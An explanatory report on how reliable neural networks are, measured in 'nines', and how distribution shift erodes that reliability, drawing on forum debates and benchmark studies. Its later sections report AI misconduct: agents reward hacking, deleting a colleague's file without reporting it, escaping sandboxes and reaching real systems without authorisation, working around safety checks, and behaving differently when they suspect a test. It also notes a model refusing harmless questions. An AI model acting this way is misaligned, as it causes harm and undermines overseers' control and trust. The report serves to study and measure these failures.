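# How neural networks reach 99% reliability and beyond, and how they lose it when conditions change

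## What do "two nines" and "distribution shift" mean?

Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks, as are the systems that recognise pedestrians for driverless cars. A network's reliability is how often it does what its users need, under the conditions in which they use it. Engineers often express high reliability by counting the nines in the success rate, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. This report covers how many nines a network can reach and whether it stays that reliable under distribution shift, which is when its inputs stop resembling the examples it learned from.

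Jono's post *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI, argues that societies should hold AI to a stricter standard than any past technology has met. A commenter replied, no later than March 2025, that getting anything that involves AI to even 99% is "extremely hard", and that four or five nines is harder still. The commenter added that AI is very sensitive to kinds of distribution shift that happen frequently, and that a system that somehow reached three nines would probably not stay there for long "without a lot of ongoing work". The same person conceded that driverless cars had roughly matched human crash rates, which showed that neural networks can reach around six nines with enough effort, and that search engines are useful despite being very unreliable.

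Someone who thinks two nines are extremely hard but six nines are achievable must be counting different things or allowing for very different amounts of work. Both differences play a part here, and the difference in counting is easier to explain.

### Counting nines

Let $p$ be the failure rate, meaning failures divided by opportunities to fail. The number of nines $n$ is then

$$n = -\log_{10} p, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p = 10^{-n}.$$

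*Nines and sigmas* (Cook, 2019) gives this rule for a system's availability, the share of time it is up. The rule works equally well for answers, tasks or miles.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per million opportunities | Downtime per year, if the count is of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 100,000 | 36.5 days |
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | 3.65 days |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | 8.8 hours |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | 53 minutes |
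| 5 | 99.999% | 10 | 5.3 minutes |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 | 32 seconds |

The scale is logarithmic, so each step down the table removes nine tenths of the remaining failures. Going from one nine to two prevents 90,000 failures per million, while going from five to six prevents nine. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI development at Tesla, calls the slow progress down such a table a "march of nines". The number of nines can be fractional, so a success rate of 99.5% is 2.3 nines, and halving the failure rate always adds about 0.3. Manufacturers sometimes use "sigmas" instead, which measure how far out in the tail of a bell curve a failure lies. By Cook's conversion, three sigmas equal just under 2.9 nines.

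People mostly come across the term in connection with computer services. Microsoft's *Reliability metrics* uses it for availability, and another reader of Jono's post suggested comparing AI with the five nines typical of servers. The comparison needs care because availability measures how much of the time a service is running, not whether its answers are correct. A chatbot that is down for only five minutes a year but gets one answer in fifty wrong has five nines of availability but only 1.7 nines of correctness.

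### Failures per what?

In the commenter's example of the cars, the same car can have anywhere from one to six nines, depending on what counts as an opportunity to fail. The comment's rate of roughly one crash per 100,000 miles is five nines per mile. The commenter pointed out that each mile contains several curves and other hazards. If there are ten, the failure rate per hazard is one in a million, or six nines. If a passenger counts ten-mile trips instead, one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, which is four nines. For an owner who covers 10,000 miles a year, the chance of a crash within the year is around one in ten, or one nine.

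There is a simple rule behind this. If one large opportunity contains $k$ small ones, and failures are rare, then the large failure rate is about $k$ times the small one, and so

$$n_{\text{small}} \approx n_{\text{large}} + \log_{10} k.$$

Dividing a system's work into pieces a thousand times smaller therefore adds three nines to its measured reliability. A language model that makes one serious mistake per hundred reports, each a thousand words long, has two nines per report and five nines per word. Only the per-report figure is much use to someone relying on the report. For the same reason, a claim that AI struggles to reach 99% is too vague to be true or false unless it specifies what counts as one opportunity for error.

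Leaving out the denominator altogether is a worse mistake, because it can reverse a ranking. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use records from four companies that tested self-driving cars on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report disengagements, the times when a car left autonomous mode. Waymo reported the most, 224, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo had driven about 2.7 million miles and Zoox just under 100,000. Per thousand miles, Waymo had 0.083 disengagements, the lowest rate of the four, and Zoox had 0.593, the highest. That is 4.1 nines per mile for Waymo and 3.2 for Zoox.

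The numerator can also mislead. Many disengagements are harmless, and if a car does something dangerous but nobody takes over, it isn't counted. One reply to the LessWrong comment makes the related point that we need to ask which things we want many nines *on*. A customer-service system might have two nines for resolving complaints but need five for never revealing another customer's address.

For most AI systems outside driving, the data needed to calculate a failure rate properly hardly exist. Pan and colleagues observe that collections of AI incidents seldom record exposure, the amount of use during which the incidents happened. For AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, exposure might be hours of work or the number of tool calls. Without exposure data, an engineer can use a list of incidents to work out what goes wrong, but not to calculate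 a failure rate.

### Accuracy, consistency and robustness

Suppose the denominator is settled and a system succeeds on 90% of tasks. That figure is its accuracy, the average correctness over some collection of tasks. It leaves open whether the system fails on the same tenth of the tasks each time or on a different tenth, and whether it would do as well if someone worded the tasks differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate these properties and give each a formula. (They also cover whether a system can predict its own failures, and how much harm the failures do.)

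Consistency is getting the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by running each task several times, finding the share $\hat p_t$ of runs on which task $t$ succeeds, and averaging $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks ten times. One solves nine of the tasks on every run and never solves the tenth. The other solves every task on nine runs out of ten. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0.64. The first is much easier to use because its users can learn which task not to give it.

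Real agents show a lot of this variation. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on web research and simulated customer service, with five runs per task. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Outcomes still differed from run to run, for reasons such as how numbers are rounded and how a busy server groups its requests.

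Robustness is getting the same result when conditions change in a way that shouldn't matter. The measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 72% when its instructions are reworded scores 0.8. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, altered the format of the data that the tools returned, and paraphrased requests, as when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". Most models handled the tool failures and altered formats well. Their scores differed far more under paraphrasing, which is odd because a human worker would hardly notice that change.

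At two or three nines, high accuracy guarantees high consistency but not robustness. The formula above implies that a system with 99% accuracy has a consistency score of at least 0.96, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a score of at least 0.996, because there are so few failures. Robustness has no such minimum, so a system can have three nines on the inputs its developers tried and almost any accuracy on inputs they did not try. A high score therefore doesn't show how closely the inputs in use resemble those in the test.

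### Where a test score comes from

Developers train a neural network by showing it a large collection of examples, the training set, and adjusting the network's weights (its internal numbers) until its outputs closely match the right answers. Success on those examples proves little, since the network may have memorised them. Developers therefore keep a second collection, the test set, out of training and count the network's errors on it. Ten errors in 10,000 test cases suggest a failure rate of 0.1%, or three nines of reliability.

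That inference assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases the network will meet in use. A distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, together with the right answers to those inputs. If the two distributions match, a larger test gives a closer estimate of how reliable the network will be in use. If they differ, a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of reliability on the test distribution, much as polling more people in the wrong country gives a more precise estimate of opinion there.

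It helps to write the failure rate as a weighted average. If $P(x)$ is how often inputs of kind $x$ turn up, and $e(x)$ is how often the network gets that kind wrong, then

$$p = \sum_x P(x)\, e(x).$$

A test set estimates this sum for one set of weights $P(x)$ and one set of right answers, either of which can change after the test.

The general problem is older than neural networks. Hard drive makers estimate how long their products will last by running a sample of them under extreme conditions, and Microsoft notes that failure rates in the field are often higher than the rated ones. *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a common conversation in machine learning. A product manager complains that a model does not work for the application, the engineer can only repeat that it did well on the test set, and both may be right.

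### Two ways for a distribution to shift

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare recording from fall 2024 gives the example of a vision model that begins to fail when the season changes and snow covers the ground. The correct label for a snowy road is still "road", but the model now receives many more pictures of snowy roads than before.

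Some invented numbers show what this can do to a count of nines. Say the model gets 0.1% of clear scenes wrong and 5% of snowy ones, and that 1% of the test set is snowy. Its failure rate on the test is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0015,$$

or about 2.8 nines. Then comes a winter in which 30% of scenes are snowy. The failure rate rises to about 0.0157, or 1.8 nines. The model has lost a whole nine although it is exactly as good at each kind of scene as it was in the summer. The weakness on snow was there all along, and the test set gave it too little weight for anyone to notice. Had the test set contained no snow at all, it would have given no hint of the problem.

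Covariate shift can be invisible to people. The same lecturer gives the example of a manufacturer updating the cameras on Google's Street View cars, which slightly changes the statistics of every new image. A person comparing the old and new images might see no difference.

In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. The DeepLearning.AI letter gives the example of a model that estimates a house's sale price from features such as its size and location. When inflation raises prices, the correct estimate for the same house goes up. If prices rise by 10%, a model that used to land within 5% of the sale price nearly every time will now miss that range nearly every time, because its estimates will be roughly 10% too low.

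A network that had learned the right answer for every kind of input would lose nothing under covariate shift, because changing the weights $P(x)$ adds no error when every $e(x)$ is zero. More varied training data can therefore give some protection against covariate shift in advance. Concept shift would hurt even that network, because what it learned is no longer true, and someone would have to supply new answers or the missing fact (here, the current price level). The two shifts often occur together in practice. For example, a housing boom raises prices and also changes which houses come up for sale.

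The letter calls the two kinds "data drift" and "concept drift", but other writers use "drift" only for a shift that builds up over time in a system already in use. This second sense is the one that matters for the claim that three nines will not last. A network does not wear out, because its weights stay the same until its developers change them, but its failure rate can still rise as seasons, cameras, prices and customers' habits move away from those in the test set. Changes to the system itself have a similar effect. Pan and colleagues argue that when developers alter the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it draws on, the evidence for a reliability figure expires, and they must retest the affected parts before relying on the old figure.

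## How reliable does an AI system need to be?

How reliable an AI system needs to be depends on how much harm one failure does and how many chances the system has to fail. Older industries often set a numerical target in advance. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That is nine nines of reliability per hour, and a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. Aviation rules allow less serious failures to happen more often. They sort failures into tiers by severity and set a probability for each tier, so a failed reading light can be far more common than a loss of control.

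The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for industrial safety equipment, numbered 1 to 4. Each level requires one more nine than the level below. An emergency shutdown valve, which acts only when something else has gone wrong, reaches SIL 4 if it fails once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed, or four to five nines. (Rabanser and colleagues give the stricter end of that range as the limit.) Equipment that works continuously needs eight to nine nines per hour to reach SIL 4.

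Engineers can promise such numbers because they know a great deal about what they are building. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post by a physicist who moved from an engineering firm into AI safety research, describes how they work. They know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, and which temperatures, loads and vibrations it will meet. They have a model that predicts the device's performance from its parts, and they run tests to check measurements against that model as well as to see whether the device passes. The post argues that nobody can write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. The author still considers these practices the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time in a new situation.

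### Checked and unchecked work

Most AI systems do jobs for which no regulator has set a target, but an owner can work one out. If a system has $N$ opportunities to fail in a year and the owner can tolerate $F$ failures a year, the failure rate must be no more than $F/N$, and so

$$n \geq \log_{10}\frac{N}{F}.$$

Suppose a company lets an agent make 100,000 changes a year to its customer database and will accept one unrecoverable mistake per decade. Then $F$ is 0.1 and the agent needs six nines per change. If an employee reviews every change and stops 99 out of 100 bad ones, four nines are enough. If the agent only drafts letters that the staff rewrite anyway, a bad draft wastes a few minutes and one nine may be enough. People can also put up with unreliable search engines because they look at the results before acting on them.

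Rabanser and colleagues list cases in which an AI system acted before anyone could check what it was doing. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Averages don't capture severity well. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a grave one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a grave violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of tasks, though few owners would consider the two equally acceptable. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other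 qualities would hide rare catastrophes. They treat any decline in safety as the breach of a hard constraint.

### How reliable are people?

Another way to set a requirement is to look at how reliably people do the work the AI would take over. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) roughly estimates human reliability in several activities, using the number of deaths or other serious failures and a guess at how many chances people had to cause one.

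| Activity | Failures | Assumed chances to fail | Failure rate per chance | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in the US | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 per mile | 1 in 10 billion | 10 |
| Commercial flying | A handful of fatal crashes per 40 million flights | 100 per flight | 1 in 1 billion | 9 |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 per operation | 1 in 60 million | 7.8 |
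| Recreational shooting | 500 accidental deaths per 10 billion rounds | 1 per round | 1 in 20 million | 7.3 |
| Serving at McDonald's | About 10 racist outbursts per 25 billion customers | 1 per customer | 1 in 2.5 billion | 9.4 |

(alyssavance writes the percentages for driving and flying with one nine too many, so the table gives the numbers that follow from the rates.) For comparison, the best models of the time had about three nines at reading handwritten digits, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reached about 4.5 nines with its text generators. alyssavance, who made the McDonald's estimate, had worked on AI for the company's drive-throughs. The developers there could not let the language model write any of its own lines, so they had to get all the dialogue approved in advance and build it in by hand.

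The number of chances to fail is a guess, and the required reliability depends heavily on it. The previous section's figure of six nines covered crashes of any kind and assumed ten hazards per mile. alyssavance counted only deaths, which adds three nines, and assumed 100 decisions per mile, which adds one more.

Several readers objected to treating each decision as a chance to kill someone. ArthurB pointed out that drivers make far more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most of the wrong ones with another decision. avturchin recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes but have time to notice and fix it. If that is right, pilots have poor reliability per action but excellent reliability per flight because they recover from their errors. Ivan Vendrov added that people avoid disaster by acting conservatively when unsure, as when a driver sees something odd ahead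 and slows down.

Gwern asked why the shooting estimate left out suicides and murders, since those victims die too. alyssavance replied that deliberate killing is more like misalignment, where an AI pursues the wrong goals, than like error. That distinction matters to whoever has to fix the problem, but very little to someone deciding whether to board a plane. A requirement based on harm has to count both deliberate killings and errors.

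The strongest objection is that many of these nines come from the systems around people rather than from the people themselves. Surgery used to be much deadlier, as the commenter Unnamed observed, and better tools, training and procedures made it safer. RedMan gave road and vehicle engineers some of the credit for the driving figure. Another reader, romeostevensit, gave the example of steering by joystick, which was more precise than a wheel in tests but led to more crashes because drivers could too easily make an extreme input by accident. Cars therefore have steering wheels, which make such slips less likely. An AI makes different mistakes, and a road system adapted to human mistakes over a century may do little to contain them.

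The estimates per decision are therefore a poor target for a neural network. The rates per mile, flight or operation are better targets, because they count outcomes and don't require guessing what happens in the driver's head. Someone still has to choose which drivers to compare the system with. ArthurB wanted driverless cars to match a rested, attentive driver. Douglas_Knight answered that the relevant comparison is the average driver the car replaces, who may be a sober taxi driver or, if cheap robotaxis attract new customers, someone driving home drunk.

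### Does dependence on AI raise the bar?

Jono's post, *AI demands unprecedented reliability*, reaches a stricter standard by a different route. The argument has four premises:

1. Societies find it hard to give up useful technologies, which can fail suddenly after people have come to depend on them. Jono's examples are the Irish potato crop, Dutch dams and banks.
2. People already depend on AI, for instance in search engines, recommendation systems and self-driving cars.
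3. AI systems depend on one another. Jono imagines a chatbot that queries a search engine and finds a page whose author had used a second chatbot to summarise a report on a Covid model, which a programmer had written with the help of a third AI.
4. This dependence will spread to medical diagnosis, electricity supply, military protection and the development of AI itself, until it exceeds people's dependence on any earlier technology.

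Jono concludes that AI must be more reliable than any past technology. A perfect track record would be necessary but not sufficient, because people have so far observed only a tiny part of the situations in which AI will operate.

The first two premises are easy to accept. The third supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because Jono concedes that chains like the one in the example fail all the time and that people still find them useful enough to build on. The potato famine illustrates a danger that counting nines can miss. Blight was a disaster because so many people relied on one vulnerable crop, which failed everywhere at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same diagnostic model, and it is unusable at each hospital on one day in 1,000. If the bad days fall at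 random, about one hospital is without the model on a typical day, and patients can go elsewhere. If the bad days coincide, all 1,000 hospitals lose it on the same day, roughly once every three years. The model has three nines of reliability in both cases. Jono's premises are a good reason to worry about simultaneous failures, but they don't show that every AI system needs more nines than a jet engine.

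One commenter replied that people should first decide which constraints need many nines of reliability, and expected that many constraints could be met far more reliably than the figures under discussion. A reader of the post on high-reliability engineering similarly suggested aiming for 99.99% on narrow tasks and treating that as one part of the solution, as vehicle engineers do. Another reader recommended the methods of Nancy Leveson, a specialist in accident prevention, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the states that make those outcomes possible. For example, if lightning must never hit a device, the device should never be outdoors in a thunderstorm.

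The post's author answered that a car with 99.99% reliability on a warm, dry indoor track might have 10% reliability or none at high speed in cold rain. The author was willing to believe that language models could reach 99.99% on a specific task in a specific situation, but noted that nobody had yet built one that users could not jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules). So choosing constraints makes the problem much smaller but does not protect against distribution shift. "Never send a payment above this limit" is also much easier to enforce than "never break the law".

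Another commenter, replying to Jono, accepted that failures will happen and focused on surviving them. Nuclear reactors have spare pumps, water sprays and heat-resistant fuel cladding, but all of these can fail. Some reactors therefore also have a passive core catcher, a floor with concrete channels that divide molten fuel into masses too small to sustain a chain reaction. The commenter concluded that developers should assume an AI will occasionally escape containment and should have a simple fallback ready. One possibility is to keep records of all large computing clusters, inspect them, and plan how to disconnect any that an AI takes over. The commenter admitted that no plan would help against an AI that could do anything.

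A fallback reduces how reliable the main system needs to be, but the fallback must be reliable too. If the main system fails once a year and the fallback fails in one of every 1,000 emergencies, disaster occurs about once every 1,000 years, provided the same event does not disable both. A fallback also needs time to act, and it cannot undo the harm once a chatbot has revealed a customer's address.

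### How often do current models misbehave?

Measured rates of unwanted behaviour are far higher than these requirements allow. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, where an agent games a task instead of doing it properly. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

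OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8% of runs, or 2.1 nines of reliability. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, or 1.1 nines. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which came last.

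Anthropic published a different kind of test in November 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards. It put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate an agent. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

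These figures show how often models fail in situations the testers chose because a model is likely to go wrong in them. A test made of ordinary tasks would need an enormous number of runs to catch any failures. In the weighted average from the previous section, the testers gave most of the weight $P(x)$ to inputs with a high error rate $e(x)$. The failure rate in ordinary use is the test result multiplied by how often such situations arise. If one task in 1,000 contains a temptation like those in Gray Swan's scenarios, a model that gives in 4.1% of the time cheats in about 0.004% of all tasks, which is 4.4 nines. If one task in five does, it cheats in 0.8%, which is 2.1 nines. Nobody can tell which estimate is closer without knowing how common the temptations are.

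The setting can greatly change how often an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256, where they could see their neighbours' work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This also gives some support to Jono's third premise, since bad behaviour in one AI system can spread to the systems that build on its work.

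Some rates measured in real work are much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the version before 5.2, reports that the model sometimes worked around safety checks or broken permission controls to finish a user's task. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, this happened in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That is at least four nines per completion, but a completion is a single response, and an agent may need a hundred of them for one task. At a rate of 0.01% per completion, a task that long would have only two nines.

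A system's failure rate can look very low if the count includes many runs in which it had little chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had such access, and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. After discovering the fourth, it searched 481 million transcripts, including many from training and unrelated tests, and found no others as serious, which makes the rate one in 120 million. The second rate looks better by more than three nines, although Claude had not changed and the number of known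 incidents had risen. Most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity for a break-in, since only 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need further review.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to detect cheating in its evaluations, and treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Pogorelec reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may misbehave more often when it meets the same situation in real use.

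User complaints avoid that problem, but they also lack a denominator. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents and classes 121 of them, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the 3.4% is the share of complaints classed as severe and can't be used as a failure rate.

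## How consistently do today's models get easy tasks right?

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often leading language models still give wrong answers to easy questions. One question comes with a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

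The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that need the same skill but change the names, the order of the clauses or the picture. A Google team asked each of 18 models every question six times, without search or other tools.

### Once, or every time

Repeated attempts allow two very different scores. Suppose a model answers a question $n$ times and gets $c$ answers right, and someone then picks $k$ of the answers at random. The chance that at least one of them is right is pass@k, and the chance that all of them are right is pass^k:

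$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

A model that gets five out of six answers to the same problem right has a pass@1 of 83% and a pass@4 of 100%. Its pass^4 is only 33%, because four answers picked at random from the six will include the wrong one two times out of three. As $k$ grows, pass@k can only rise and pass^k can only fall. Pass@k is useful for finding out whether a model can solve a problem at all, while pass^k is more useful to someone who needs the job done properly every time.

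The strictest score in the test is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four questions in a family four times. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 values. The table gives this score for five of the models at their highest tested settings. The last column is calculated from pass@1, assuming that failures are independent of each other.

| Model | One answer right (pass@1) | All 16 right | All 16 right if failures were independent |
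|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 1.7 nines per answer and 1.1 nines per set of 16. All 18 models almost always got at least one of the 16 right, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Some failures were refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions were harmless, and this lowered its score on the strictest measure by 4.4 percentage points.

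If errors were independent, the models would have scored much lower than they did. GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored $0.978^{16} \approx 70\%$. If it instead always failed on 2.2% of the questions and never failed on the rest, repeating a question would make no difference, so only the four different questions would count and it would have scored $0.978^4 \approx 91.5\%$. Its measured score of 92.4% is very close to that. It got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong on every attempt and made hardly any mistakes on the others.

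Other models were less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Asking again can help with the second group. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, was right 74.8% of the time on a single attempt, but at least one of four attempts was right 85.4% of the time. For GPT-6.2 Astra the same figures are 97.8% and 97.9%, so a user who suspects a mistake gains almost nothing by asking again.

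A model's persistent failures mostly fall on individual questions rather than whole skills, which makes them harder to plan around. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually failed on only one and got the other three right on all six attempts. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three questions in that family produced 11 wrong answers in total. Testing only those three would have given little warning about the fourth, and switching to another company's model would probably not have helped.

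### Pictures and reasoning effort

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most commonly by misjudging a position, direction or path, or by miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues had a language model assign a cause to each wrong answer, and a second model gave the same cause in 84% of cases. In another 8% of the wrong answers, a model answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This is a very small distribution shift, because the question closely resembles many training examples but has a different answer.

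Most of these models can write out reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much. At its lowest tested setting, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and got all 16 answers right on 74.3% of questions. At its highest setting, it wrote an average of 204 tokens and got all 16 right on 92.4%. Its pass@4, the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in four tries, was 97.9% at both settings. The extra reasoning hardly changed how many questions the model could solve, but it made the model solve them much more consistently.

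Reasoning helped far more with text than with pictures. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score rose from 55.1% at low effort to 97.5% at high effort, while on vision questions it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A model that misreads a picture can then reason carefully from the wrong facts. Not every model benefited overall. Gemini 4 Neon scored 86.8% at low effort and 85.8% at its highest effort, a difference small enough to be chance.

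### People on the same questions

Four people, working alone with pen and paper, tried each original question. On the 136 originals in the final test, individual answers were right 90.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8%, but the two figures can't be compared directly because of how the team selected the questions.

One selection rule put the models at a disadvantage. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models available by early summer 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Variants had to pass a similar test with seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the final results came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so few of them were used to select the questions, but newer models often share the weaknesses of older ones. Another rule favoured the people, because the team removed every question that fewer than three of the four had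 solved. Before that step, a single person's accuracy was 80.3%.

The human participants also saw only the original questions, once each. If their mistakes were independent, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get all 16 right about 21% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because people may have persistent blind spots too, but nobody in the study attempted the full set.

It is safer to compare the kinds of questions that people and models got wrong most often. People did worst on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and best on vision (84%), while the models did best on mathematical and rule-following questions (98%) and worst on vision (83%). People who supervise an AI system may therefore leave a task unchecked because it seems easy to them, even though the model gets it wrong.

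The selection also means that 97.8% is not GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on easy questions in general. If one everyday question in 20 were as hard for the model as these, and it never failed on the others, its overall failure rate would be 0.11%, which is just under three nines of reliability. The share could be larger or smaller, and Kelly and colleagues did not try to estimate it. They did find that the best current models still have fixed blind spots on questions that most people can answer in a minute or so.

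### Agents that use tools

Rabanser and colleagues found that 24 months of rapid gains in AI agents' accuracy had brought only small gains in their reliability. They used tasks from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The 165 tasks from GAIA involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The 26 from τ-bench involve simulated customer service for an airline. The team excluded the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because they contained errors such as wrong reference answers.

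To test robustness, the team had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction, with typos and abbreviations, and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

Newer models were clearly better calibrated. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. Newer agents were also safer, in the narrow sense that they broke fewer of the rules they were given. On τ-bench, the remaining violations were most often wrong charges or refunds.

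Models improved much more slowly at telling their successes from their failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which results to check. On τ-bench, newer models were somewhat better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, though most models' ratings were still little better than chance. On GAIA, models showed no clear improvement, and some of the newest did worse than their predecessors.

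Consistency also barely improved. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Their scoring method may also contribute, because an agent that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. If it starts to succeed some of the time, it becomes more useful, but its consistency score falls.

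The good results for tool failures may not show that agents handle faults well. According to the outline of the code in the paper's appendix, the test software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the injected faults therefore reach the agent, affecting roughly 2% of all tool calls.

### Will capable models simply become reliable?

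Researchers still need to measure consistency and robustness separately from capability until agents come close to perfection. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. In their appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

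The objection is stronger on easy questions than that answer implies, because variation between runs does seem to fade as accuracy approaches 100%. The newest model in their study dates from May 2026, and later models are noticeably more consistent. Kelly and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a pass@4 of 89.9% and a pass^4 of 80.7%, a gap of about nine points. The gap was under four points for Claude Fable 5.2 and less than half a point for GPT-6.2 Astra.

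The failures on particular pictures and wordings are harder to dismiss. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which hardly varied between runs, failed on some questions while solving close variants of them every time. More capability may remove those failures too, but an owner can't infer that they are gone from a model's consistency between runs. On long, open-ended tasks like GAIA's, agents had not come close to being accurate enough that they would necessarily be consistent.

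### Narrow systems with three or more nines

Some systems that do a single job are far more reliable than any of these models, at least under stated conditions. Face recognition is the best-known example that relies on neural networks. A network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and the software declares a match if two lists are similar enough. The software can match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photos of the same person (a miss). The owner sets how similar the lists must be, and a stricter threshold means fewer false matches but more misses.

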